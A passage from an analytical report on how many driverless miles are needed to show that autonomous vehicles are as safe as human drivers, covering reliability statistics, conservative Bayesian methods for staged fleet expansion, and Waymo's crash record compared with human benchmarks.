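| Estimate the rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a fleet 20 percent safer is safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

This is why companies usually publish injury comparisons long before they can say anything about deaths. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), who work at Waymo, compared injury crashes with human benchmarks after 7.14 million driverless miles. At the 2013 national rates, human drivers would cause about 5.5 reported injuries and 0.08 deaths over that distance. Those numbers allow a rough comparison of injuries, but a record with no deaths would provide almost no evidence about the death rate.

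An injury record is useful in its own right, but using it as evidence about deaths requires an assumption about how the two are related. Suppose a fleet drives 3.9 million miles without hurting or killing anyone. Its upper bound for injuries is then 77 per 100 million miles, which equals the human rate. Its upper bound for deaths is also 77 per 100 million miles, about 70 times the human rate of 1.09. To lower that bound to 1.09, the operator has to assume that the fleet would have about one death for every 71 injuries, as human drivers do. Without that assumption, the fleet would have to drive another 271 million miles without a death to reach the same bound.

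If the assumption is wrong, a fleet could injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do but kill more. For example, a fleet might injure people half as often as human drivers but have more severe crashes, with one death for every 30 injuries. Its death rate would be about 1.28 per 100 million miles, 18 percent above the human rate.

The ratio could also move in the fleet's favour. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol is a factor in 41 percent of fatal crashes in the US. If it plays a smaller part in minor crashes, replacing drunk drivers with software should reduce deaths by more than it reduces injuries. A car that sees and brakes well enough to avoid ordinary crashes should also avoid many fatal ones. But this doesn't hold for the kind of hazard that worries Koopman and Wagner, which comes up once per 100 million miles and confuses the software completely. A fleet has about a 4 percent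 chance of meeting any one such hazard in 3.9 million miles.

An operator can check part of the assumption with data it already has. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries for every 190 reported crashes. If the fleet's crashes injure people about as often, that is some support for assuming they also kill people about as often as human drivers' crashes do. If they injure people more often, the regulator has good reason to reject less serious events as a stand-in for deaths.

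Minor crashes are also harder to count. People often don't report a scraped bumper, whereas a driverless fleet can log every contact. Kalra and Paddock estimate that human drivers have 382 crashes per 100 million miles when unreported ones are included, twice the reported rate. So the same fleet could look worse than human drivers if compared with their reported crashes and better if compared with all of them. Deaths rarely go unreported, which is one reason regulators keep using them even though death rates take more miles to measure.

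### The older result for software

Computer scientists worked through the same calculation more than two decades before RAND did, with much stricter targets. Civil aviation uses a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why such a strict target can make sense. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a 30-year life would have about a 10 percent chance of even one catastrophic failure from a given system, and that system is probably one of many on board that could cause a disaster.

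Under the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets the target takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers would have to wait over 1.1 million years for a single failure with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Reliably distinguishing this system from one ten times worse would take three failures, and therefore 342 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli add that test budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

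Debugging doesn't get around this problem, though engineers had hoped it would. In this approach, a team tests a program, fixes each fault it finds, and extrapolates from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to under 0.1 percent over the first six repairs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones rarely cause failures and each repair improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can give confidence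 that it hasn't.

Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. Several teams can write the same program separately, and the system can use the output that most versions agree on, so that one version's failure does no harm. If each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. However, when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Different programmers find the same cases difficult. To check independence at aviation's level of reliability, engineers would have to wait for joint failures, which would again take centuries of testing.

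Littlewood and Strigini also state the result as a simple rule. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for t hours without a failure should give it even odds of running another t hours without one. By this rule, 50,000 miles without a failure justify even odds of another 50,000, but only about a 5 percent chance of another million. Confidence in much longer runs has to come from something other than the failure-free record. An engineer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, must believe the odds are nearly that good before testing starts.

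A developer's good reputation is weaker support for that belief than one might hope. If all ten systems produced by a development method have succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will succeed. That leaves about an 8 percent chance that it will miss its target, which is high when the target is one failure in a billion hours.

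Regulators responded by changing their requirements. Littlewood and Strigini quote aviation guidelines that set no numerical requirement for software errors and rely on good development practice, which they consider insufficient. British nuclear guidelines instead barred assessors from ever assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked, so a plant that needed better protection had to have a separate safety system. The nuclear approach seems more honest because it limits claims to what the evidence can support.

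Safety targets are easier to demonstrate for cars than for aircraft, because the EU's indicative figure of one death per ten million hours is 100 times looser than the aviation target. Demonstrating that cars meet it would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 750 million miles at 25 mph. A large commercial fleet could drive that far, though no test programme will.

### What the objections change

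In the mailing-list exchange with Strigini, Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, asked why RAND assumed only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for one hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, and Jones called RAND's 400-year calculation "just silly". Strigini replied that RAND was asking whether test-driving could justify allowing mass operation, which is a different question from whether a fleet already in mass operation has proved safe enough.

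Both arguments are right, but they answer different questions. Jones's numbers show that the evidence will arrive once enough cars are on the road, but by then the public has already taken the risk. At the human death rate, his fleet would kill about 96 people while driving 8.8 billion miles. The objection does give a regulator a way to schedule a review instead of requiring an impossible test. If the 5,000 taxis that Tesla is now allowed to run around Las Vegas each drove 250 miles a day, they would reach 275 million miles in about seven months. At the same daily mileage, the ten taxis allowed under the interim order would have needed about 300 years.

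Another objection is that RAND's calculation leaves out the developer's simulations, design reviews and backup systems. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) includes the confidence that such evidence provides before road testing. An assessor who is already 90 percent sure that a car is 100 times as safe as human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to become 95 percent sure that it is at least as safe as they are. An assessor who starts only 10 percent sure that the car is 100 times as safe needs 476 million. Compared with RAND's 275 million, strong earlier evidence can therefore cut the required distance to a quarter, while weak evidence can raise it by almost three quarters. Even 69 million miles is nearly 1,400 times California's 50,000, and it is enough only if the developer can justify the 90 percent.

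The 2017 blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* argues that regulators don't need proof that a car is better than human drivers, only good reason to think it is unlikely to be much worse. They can then let it operate under close watch and withdraw it if too many incidents follow. Kalra and Paddock accept that a test of this kind could need fewer miles. Showing that a fleet's death rate is at most twice the human rate takes 137 million miles without a death, and showing that it is at most ten times the human rate takes 27 million. In return for needing fewer miles, the regulator has to tolerate the possibility that the car is up to twice, or ten times, as deadly as a human driver.

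Withdrawal works better than it might seem, because evidence that a fleet is unsafe can arrive much sooner than evidence that it is safe. A fleet as safe as human drivers has only a 5 percent chance of a death in its first 4.7 million miles, so a death that early is a serious warning. Two deaths within 33 million miles, or three within 75 million, are equally unlikely for such a fleet. These counts should include deaths that another driver caused, because the human rate includes them.

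If a fleet drives 33 million miles without a death, we can be 95 percent confident that its death rate is no more than about eight times the human rate, or about one death every 11 million miles. That might be enough to justify keeping the fleet running at its present size, but it's weak support for running one ten times as large.

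## Expanding operation in stages

How far a regulator can let a fleet grow after it starts operating without failures depends partly on the miles driven and partly on how confident the regulator already was in the system. Conservative Bayesian inference combines the two. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor must assign a probability to every possible failure rate before operation starts, which hardly anyone can do honestly. The conservative version requires only one or two beliefs that the assessor can defend. It then uses the least favourable probabilities that fit those beliefs, so the result doesn't depend on optimistic guesses about the rest.

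### How the calculation works

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* derives the figure of 69 million miles for an assessor who wants to be 95 percent confident that a car is at least as safe as human drivers.

1. The assessor states a belief about the car. In the main example, it is 90 percent confidence that the car is at least 100 times as safe as human drivers, which means no more than one death per 9 billion miles.
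2. The assessor puts the remaining 10 percent where it does the most damage to the claim, which is just above the human death rate. A car ten times as deadly as human drivers would soon have a fatal crash. A car only slightly worse than they are fails the requirement too, but is as hard as possible to catch.
3. The assessor works out how likely each of these two cars is to drive n miles without a death. Over 69 million miles, the safe car has a 99 percent chance and the other car a 47 percent chance.
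4. Bayes' rule turns those chances into new odds. The assessor starts at 9 to 1 in favour of the safe car and needs 19 to 1, which is 95 percent confidence. The record therefore has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1.

If p is the human death rate and ε is the rate in the assessor's belief, then

n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles.

The whole saving over RAND's 275 million comes from the 90 percent. An assessor who started at even odds would need 273 million.

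The same belief increases the mileage required if someone dies. The assessor also has to set a limit on how safe the car could be, and the example uses one death per million billion miles because a tyre or an engine can always fail. A car that safe would almost never have killed anyone, so a single death counts heavily against the hypothesis that the car is safe. By the same formula, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, whereas the method without prior beliefs would require 435 million. A strong prior belief therefore reduces the requirement by about 200 million miles if there have been no deaths, but adds more than a billion after one.

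The assumption that looks most pessimistic is also not always the least favourable one. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) warn against spreading doubt evenly over all failure probabilities from 0 to 1. Suppose an assessor who is 50 percent sure that a system has no dangerous fault spreads the other 50 percent this way. This looks very cautious because it implies that a faulty system would fail on half its uses on average. But a short clean record rules out nearly all such systems. After 1,000 clean uses, the assessor would put the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 at about 1 in 2,000. In the worst case that fits the same 50 percent belief, the chance is about 1 in 6.

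### Where 90 percent confidence could come from

One death per 9 billion miles is a very strong claim to be 90 percent sure of. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues describe how nuclear experts struggled with a far weaker claim about much simpler software during the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s. The experts couldn't agree that the evidence showed the plant's main protection system would fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 instead, after a review showed that this was enough, partly because the plant had a simpler hardware backup. Extensive testing later supported the 1 in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

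A car might have a similar backup called a safety monitor, a separate system that detects danger and can stop the vehicle. If the monitor is simple and doesn't use machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, think this could justify high confidence in a heavy truck in an open mine or a driverless metro. They don't make that claim for cars on public roads, where dangerous situations can be too complex for a simple monitor to detect and passengers expect to arrive in reasonable time.

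The developer's earlier products are another source of confidence. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which an assessor is 95 percent confident that a development process produces fault-free systems at least 90 percent of the time.

| Earlier systems from the same process | Clean uses of each | Remaining doubt |
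|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5 percent |
| 10 | 10,000 | 2 percent |
| 10 | 1 million | 2 percent |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.05 percent |

The extra uses add nothing because the example assumes that a faulty system fails about once in 1,000 uses, so 10,000 uses without a failure are already enough to show that each product is not faulty. More products would help a great deal, but few developers have 50 similar earlier products to cite.

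The remaining option is to rely on expert judgement. Strigini and Povyakalo note that people estimate probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees comparatively few products and rarely learns their true failure rates. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) suggest making the question more concrete by asking aircraft certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of requirements would ever fail because of a flaw those requirements should have prevented. They also suggest counting the systems in service that have never had such a failure. Driverless cars are too new for such a count to include many systems. For now, the 69 million figure is more useful for showing how much good prior evidence would help than for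 deciding how far any particular car needs to drive.

### The confidence horizon

A regulator deciding on the next stage needs to know only the chance of completing that stage without a serious failure, not the failure rate over the system's whole life. A modest operating record can provide useful evidence about that chance.

Rushby and colleagues argue that aircraft certification already works this way. Airbus A320-series aircraft had made more than 62 million flights by the time they wrote, while flight tests before certification might supply only about 1,000. A test programme of that size could not support a prediction about the aircraft type's whole service life. But a regulator could be confident about the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without a serious failure, they add to the evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger. Rushby and colleagues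 offered this as a theory of what certifiers implicitly do, and planned to ask certifiers whether they found it plausible.

Bishop and colleagues turn the idea into a rule for expanding a fleet. They start with P, the probability that the system has no design fault that could cause a mishap. A mishap can be any event the regulator wants to avoid, such as a serious crash caused by the driving software. The system has operated for some time without a mishap, and the operator wants to add k times as much operation.

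If the system has no dangerous fault, it will get through any amount of operation. If it has one, let x be the chance that it would have survived the past operation. Its chance of surviving both the past and the next stage is x multiplied by itself k + 1 times, because the two together are k + 1 times as long as the past alone. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of no mishap in the next stage:

(P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)x).

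Because x is unknown, the method uses the value between 0 and 1 that gives the lowest chance of no mishap. The real chance is at least that high.

With P = 0.92 and k = 5, the result is 100 percent if x is 0, because a fault that severe would already have caused a failure, and also if x is 1, because the fault would never cause one. The minimum is at x = 0.69, where the formula gives 0.929/0.975, or about 95 percent. The worst case is therefore a faulty system with a 69 percent chance of surviving the past operation, but only an 11 percent chance of surviving both the past operation and the next stage.

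The confidence horizon is the amount of future operation for which the chance of a mishap stays under a chosen limit. With P = 0.92 and a limit of 5 percent, the horizon is five times the amount of past operation. The table gives the values of P that Bishop and colleagues calculate for other horizons. Its second column applies to a fleet that grows at a steady rate.

| Future operation as a multiple of past (k) | Calendar time as a multiple of past, steadily growing fleet | P needed for 90 percent confidence | P needed for 95 percent | P needed for 99 percent |
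|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.05 | 89 percent | 95 percent | 99 percent |
| 10 | 2.32 | 86 percent | 93 percent | 99 percent |
| 5 | 1.45 | 84 percent | 92 percent | 98 percent |
| 3 | 1.00 | 80 percent | 90 percent | 98 percent |
| 1 | 0.41 | 67 percent | 82 percent | 96 percent |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 26 percent | 50 percent | 86 percent |

When the next stage is no longer than the past period of operation, a clean record can add a lot to confidence. An assessor who began 82 percent sure that the system was free of dangerous faults can be 95 percent sure that it will repeat its clean run. For a stage 100 times as long as the past period, the assessor has to be about 95 percent sure before operation starts to reach the same confidence, so the record contributes almost nothing. A regulator who approves a very large expansion is therefore relying on the design evidence.

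### Growing fleets

An operator with a fixed fleet can measure the horizon in time. At k = 5, a clean year supports five more years of operation. But a growing fleet uses up the permitted operation faster with every car it adds.

An operator that adds ten cars a month has 120 cars after a year, but only about 720 car-months of experience, because most of the cars joined partway through. At k = 5, this experience supports another 3,600 car-months. If the fleet keeps growing at the same rate, it will use these up in about 17 months, whereas a fixed fleet of 60 cars, which would have gained the same experience in the first year, would take 60 months.

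The general result follows because a steadily growing fleet's total operation rises with the square of time. Past and future operation together are k + 1 times past operation, so the total time is √(k + 1) times the time already spent. Subtracting the time already spent leaves √(k + 1) − 1 times that amount. For k = 5 this multiple is 1.45, so one clean year supports a little under a year and a half more. The multiple is the same at any constant pace, whether the operator adds ten cars a month or a thousand.

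Faster growth shortens the horizon immediately. Bishop and colleagues consider an operator with a horizon of 7.2 years after five years of steady growth. The horizon falls to 5.8 years if the operator doubles production and to 4.5 years if it quadruples production. In another example, an operator runs a pilot of five vehicles for two years, then starts adding ten a month. The clean record would have covered the five vehicles for another ten years, but it covers the growing fleet for only about ten months. If the operator instead adds three vehicles a month for the first year before moving to ten, the horizon never falls below about 15 months. A regulator can therefore use a permit to limit the rate of growth so that the horizon always extends past the next review.

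The horizon also shows that Tesla's 24 days with at most ten taxis in Las Vegas could support little further operation. Ten taxis running every day would have built up 240 taxi-days, and at k = 5 a clean record of that length supports another 1,200. A fleet growing steadily to 5,000 taxis over a year would use up those 1,200 taxi-days in under two weeks, and 5,000 taxis running at once would do so in about six hours.

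### One car, then three, then nine

Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to believe that an ordinary road car has no dangerous faults. In their example of a test fleet, the assessor is 80 percent confident that the cars have no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres. If the rate is that low and each car drives 10,000 km a month, the fleet has at most a 1 percent chance of an accident in its first 100 car-months. Cars that safe are nearly the same as cars without faults over such a short period, so the assessor can use the formula with P = 0.8. For 90 percent confidence in each new stage, the table gives k = 3.

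| Stage | Cars | Car-months completed by the end | Further car-months supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Month 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Month 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |
| Next 4.3 months | 9 | 52 | 156 |

The nine cars in the third month use less than the 12 car-months available. If the operator then stops adding cars, the 39 car-months will last the fleet 4.3 months. The 156 car-months in the last row exceed the 100 for which the approximation holds, so the operator could not use all of them without better evidence.

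The first month has no operational record behind it, so the only assurance is the assessor's original 80 percent confidence, and the chance of an accident could be as high as about 20 percent. A regulator who wants that chance to be no more than 10 percent at every stage needs either stronger evidence before the first car starts or a safety driver in the car.

The total risk of a mishap caused by a dangerous fault can't exceed 1 − P, or 20 percent when P is 0.8, however many stages there are, because a system without such a fault never has such a mishap. Multiplying a 90 percent chance of success across ten stages gives a 65 percent chance of at least one mishap. That figure is too high because the 10 percent risk for each stage is a worst case that can't occur at every stage. A fault likely to show itself in month two would probably not have stayed hidden until month five.

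This ceiling limits the chance of having any mishap at all, not the number or severity of mishaps. It is also only as accurate as P. An assessor who puts P at 80 percent when the evidence supports 50 has unknowingly more than doubled the possible risk. The stages limit risk while the developer collects more evidence, but they don't prove that the car is as safe as a human driver. By the end of the example, the fleet would have driven 520,000 km, which is almost no evidence about a rate of one accident per 100 million km.

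Some of that evidence has to come from further simulation and verification. If an assessor believes only that the system fails on fewer than one use in 1,000, the calculation will still use a failure rate of one in 1,000 even after a billion uses without a failure. To benefit fully from a long record, the assessor needs grounds for claiming a lower failure rate at the start.

### What can break the calculation

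A single mishap removes all the confidence the method had built up. The probability that the system has no dangerous fault drops to zero, and the worst case for a faulty system is very bad. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength, because engineers normally respond to a mishap by taking the product out of service, then either finding and fixing the fault or showing that the mishap had another cause.

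That reaction makes sense early on, when an accident is a very bad sign. But even an acceptably safe fleet has about a 50 percent chance of an accident by the time it has driven 70 percent of its average distance between accidents. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend the method for road cars early in their operation, and for small fleets that might never have an accident. Later, a regulator has to count accidents and estimate their rate.

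Like the simpler calculations, this one assumes that the system and its use don't change. One test car can't sample all the regions where a fleet will later drive, and the mix of driving conditions can change even within the approved area. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, shows with constructed examples that pooling miles from different road conditions can make estimates too optimistic, including those from conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles without a death, 95 million of them on motorways. The pooled record gives an upper bound of 3 deaths per 100 million miles, but the 5 million miles on city streets alone give a bound of 60. If the operator now wants to run mainly in cities, the bound of 60 is the relevant one. Popov recommends estimating a separate accident rate for each type of condition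 and weighting it by how often the car meets that condition.

Uses may also depend on each other, since a car that has just had an easy minute is likely to have another. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that an assessor can include doubt about independence in the conservative calculation. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give an example in which confidence first rises and then falls, eventually towards zero, as the clean record grows. This happens because a very long run without failures starts to look like a long spell of easy conditions, which a poor system could also survive. The simple calculation remains a good guide for longer when the assessor has less doubt about independence.

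### Logs that don't separate types of failure

Salako and Muhammad are mainly concerned with a record that shows when a system failed but not how. Their example is a safety monitor that checks each move the driving software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger. Before operation, the assessor is 90 percent confident that the monitor fails no more than about once in 9 billion decisions.

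The detail in the log matters only if the monitor fails. In the example, it fails once, after about 900 billion correct decisions, and the question is then how many more correct decisions would restore the assessor's earlier 95 percent confidence.

| What the assessor has | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|
| A log that records only "failure" | About 10 billion |
| A log that gives the type, and evidence that neither type can be rarer than a set minimum | About 10 trillion |
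| A log that gives the type, and evidence of a minimum only for both types together | No number is enough |

In a fleet of 5,000 cars whose monitors each made ten decisions a second, 10 billion decisions would take a little over two days and 10 trillion would take more than six years. An operator with the less detailed log could therefore return to full operation within three days, based on a calculation that looks conservative. The figures illustrate the effect for one component, and Salako and Muhammad don't convert them into crash rates.

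The gap arises because a monitor can be excellent overall while nearly all its rare failures are of one type. Suppose the assessor initially thought a good monitor might raise an occasional false alarm but almost never miss a danger. If the one failure is a missed danger, it is very strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. An assessor who knows only that something failed can't draw this conclusion. Conservative Bayesian inference guarantees the worst case only for the evidence it uses, so leaving out a detail such as the type of failure can make the answer more optimistic.

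If the records don't show which type each failure was, the assessor can still calculate confidence safely by working it out for every possible combination of types and using the lowest result. Two unexplained failures, for example, could be two false alarms, two missed dangers or one of each. The lowest result may be much more pessimistic than the truth, and in some cases it is zero, so operators have a good reason to log the type of each failure from the first day.

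For a monitor like this one, Salako and Muhammad would ideally want every decision logged, including the correct ones, in enough detail for someone to judge it later.

| What to record | What it allows an assessor to do |
|---|---|
| Software version and configuration | Keep records of different versions apart |
| Place, weather, light, speed and type of road | Count failures separately for each set of conditions |
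| The sensor and vehicle data the monitor used | Reconstruct the situation |
| The monitor's decision | Compare it with the right one |
| The right decision, and how someone established it | Separate false alarms from missed dangers, and check doubtful cases |

The last row is the hardest to fill in. When the monitor allows a move, analysts can usually tell from the log soon afterwards whether the move was safe. When it brakes, it changes what happens next, so a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Analysts have to use the stored data to simulate what would have happened without braking, and the result depends on their assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted. Keeping this much data is expensive but possible. In a large US trial of connected vehicles in 2012 and 2013, the equipment recorded data ten times a second alongside video, and analysts later used these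 records to tell valid alerts from false and missed ones.

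## Reading a large record: Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, publishes both its driverless mileage and a list of its crashes, so outsiders can analyse its record in more detail than any other operator's. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), traces the growth from 74,000 miles without a human driver in 2020 to about 40 million in 2024. The total had reached 170.7 million by the end of 2025. Waymo now reports 271.3 million miles through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. More than a third of those miles date from the first half of 2026.

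### How Waymo counts crashes and builds the human benchmark

The crash counts come from reports that the federal agency NHTSA requires from every operator. Until June 2025, operators had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Police records on human drivers leave out most such contacts, so Waymo compares only crashes with a reported injury, an airbag deployment, or a serious injury or death. It includes crashes regardless of who caused them and categorizes each by the worst injury to anyone involved.

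For the most serious category, Waymo requests the police report on each crash it reported as serious or fatal. It counts the crash if the police recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. If it can't get the report before publication, it marks the case "unknown".

Waymo constructs the human benchmark in four steps.

1. It takes police-reported crashes and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, keeping passenger vehicles and leaving out motorways.
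2. It counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. The average US crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so the national rate in 2022 was 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles but only 1.9 crashes. Setting a fleet's crashed vehicles against the 1.9 would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.
3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which are often dense areas with high crash rates.
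4. For the injury category only, it raises the human rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates people never report.

The fourth step raises the human injury rate by almost half. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, and without this step the figure would be about 74 percent. The benchmarks for airbags and serious injuries have no such correction, so those comparisons probably understate Waymo's performance slightly.

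Waymo also leaves crashes out of the comparison if nothing touched its car, because police files wouldn't list a car that wasn't hit either. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a motorway and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. If nothing touched the Waymo, that crash is in the federal reports but not in the comparison.

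### Three serious crashes against an expected 58

Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the benchmark, a 95 percent reduction. Those figures imply that human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance and that Waymo had three.

Three is a small count, so the result needs an interval. The exact 95 percent interval runs from 0.62 to 8.77. If the true average were above 8.77, the chance of a count of three or fewer would be less than 2.5 percent, and if it were below 0.62, so would the chance of three or more. Dividing both limits by 58 gives a ratio between 0.01 and 0.15, so Waymo's rate is between 85 and 99 percent below the benchmark. The benchmark covers billions of miles, so it adds almost no statistical uncertainty.

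It could still be wrong for other reasons. About 33 of the 58 expected crashes are from San Francisco, where Waymo drove only 30 percent of its miles, because the benchmark there is almost four times the one for Phoenix. But even if the San Francisco benchmark were twice as high as it should be, Waymo would still have had 93 percent fewer serious crashes than expected.

The published reduction has risen with each update, from 92 percent in March (Waymo, 2026) to 94 percent in June (Waymo, 2026) and 95 percent in the latest. All three figures imply the same three crashes, so the reduction rose because the cars drove about 100 million more miles without adding a crash to the count. Even at the earlier crash rate, a run like that had about a 17 percent chance of happening, so the rise doesn't show that the software improved.

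Missing police reports are another possible explanation. The figures for Phoenix imply one serious or fatal crash there, but at least two seem to qualify. Boing Boing (2025) reported that a motorcyclist died in Tempe on 14 September 2025 after rear-ending an empty Waymo and then being hit by another car. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report of a June 2026 crash in Scottsdale, in which a fast-moving SUV hit a Waymo waiting at a red light and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. The police may have rated those injuries as less than incapacitating, or the case may be one of the unknowns. The reduction would be 93 percent with four crashes in the count and could be as low as 82, or 90 percent with six and could be as low as 77.

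### How many of the crashes were fatal

Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for fatal crashes because it says it hasn't driven far enough for a significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes through 2024. NBC Bay Area described a collision in San Francisco in January 2025 as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car, and the Tempe crash followed in September. If Waymo's three serious crashes include both, the record contains two or three fatal crashes, apart from any unknown cases.

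To compare Waymo with human drivers, we need a human rate in the same units. Teoh and colleagues count 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on surface streets in four of Waymo's areas. That is 2.2 vehicles per 100 million miles, about twice the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, partly because it includes every vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles.

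| Fatal crashes in the record | Rate per 100 million miles | 95 percent upper bound | Upper bound relative to human drivers | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than theirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.3 | 1.05 times | 286 million |
| 3 | 1.11 | 2.9 | 1.3 times | 352 million |

The best estimate is that Waymo's fatal crash rate is a half to two thirds lower than that of human drivers, but the record doesn't quite rule out an equal rate. AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* quotes journalist Kelsey Piper's estimate that fatal crashes are at least 3.2 times rarer for Waymos. On these counts, a factor of three is reasonable as a central estimate but too high as a lower bound.

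At four million miles a week, Waymo would have reached 286 million miles by the end of July. Doing so without another death would still not amount to passing a test, because nobody had set in advance how many deaths were allowed.

The death count can also be used to check whether serious injuries are a good stand-in for deaths. On these benchmarks, about one in ten of the serious crashes expected of human drivers would be fatal. At least two of Waymo's three serious crashes were fatal. If its serious crashes were as likely to be fatal as those of human drivers, there would be only about a 3 percent chance of that happening. Crashes with serious but non-fatal injuries may be missing from the count, or the few serious crashes Waymo still has may mostly be violent ones that other drivers cause. In either case, a regulator shouldn't read "95 percent fewer serious crashes" as "95 percent fewer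 deaths".

### Which types of crash have fallen most

A low overall crash rate could hide a type of crash that the software makes more common. The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares rates for 11 crash types over the first 56.7 million driverless miles, through January 2025. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96 percent lower than the human benchmark, with an interval from 87 to 99 percent. Injury rates were also significantly lower for crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or a single vehicle, and for secondary crashes. No type was significantly more common than among human drivers, though for rare types this is weak evidence that the software causes no increase.

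Waymo's figures through June 2026 show much the same pattern on nearly five times the mileage.

| Crashes with any reported injury | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96 percent fewer |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48 percent fewer |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93 percent fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97 percent fewer |
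| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86 percent fewer |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59 percent fewer |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82 percent fewer |

Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear, and in most of those the Waymo is probably the car in front. In the more serious two-vehicle rear-end crashes in the IIHS data, another driver hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit another vehicle twice. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that across all driverless operators, driverless cars were hit about eight times for every time they hit another vehicle in rear-end crashes above a set severity. Human drivers in general hit and are hit equally often in such crashes.

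A car that brakes abruptly is more likely to be hit from behind. Jang looked for signs of this in how the cars were moving at impact and found none. Teoh and colleagues estimate that other drivers rear-end Waymos 40 percent less often per mile than human-driven cars, but their uncertainty interval just includes no difference.

### The insurance institute's analysis

Teoh and colleagues studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 without using Waymo's benchmark or its selection of crashes. They read operators' accounts of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they counted every "maybe" as a yes. That left 159 crashes, 64 of which involved a driverless Waymo. They compared Waymo's rate of these crashes with the rate of all police-reported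 crashes on surface streets in the same urban areas.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, overall, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries. The results vary widely by city. The intervals below are exact intervals for the number of Waymo crashes, with the human rate taken as known.

| | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Difference | 95 percent interval |
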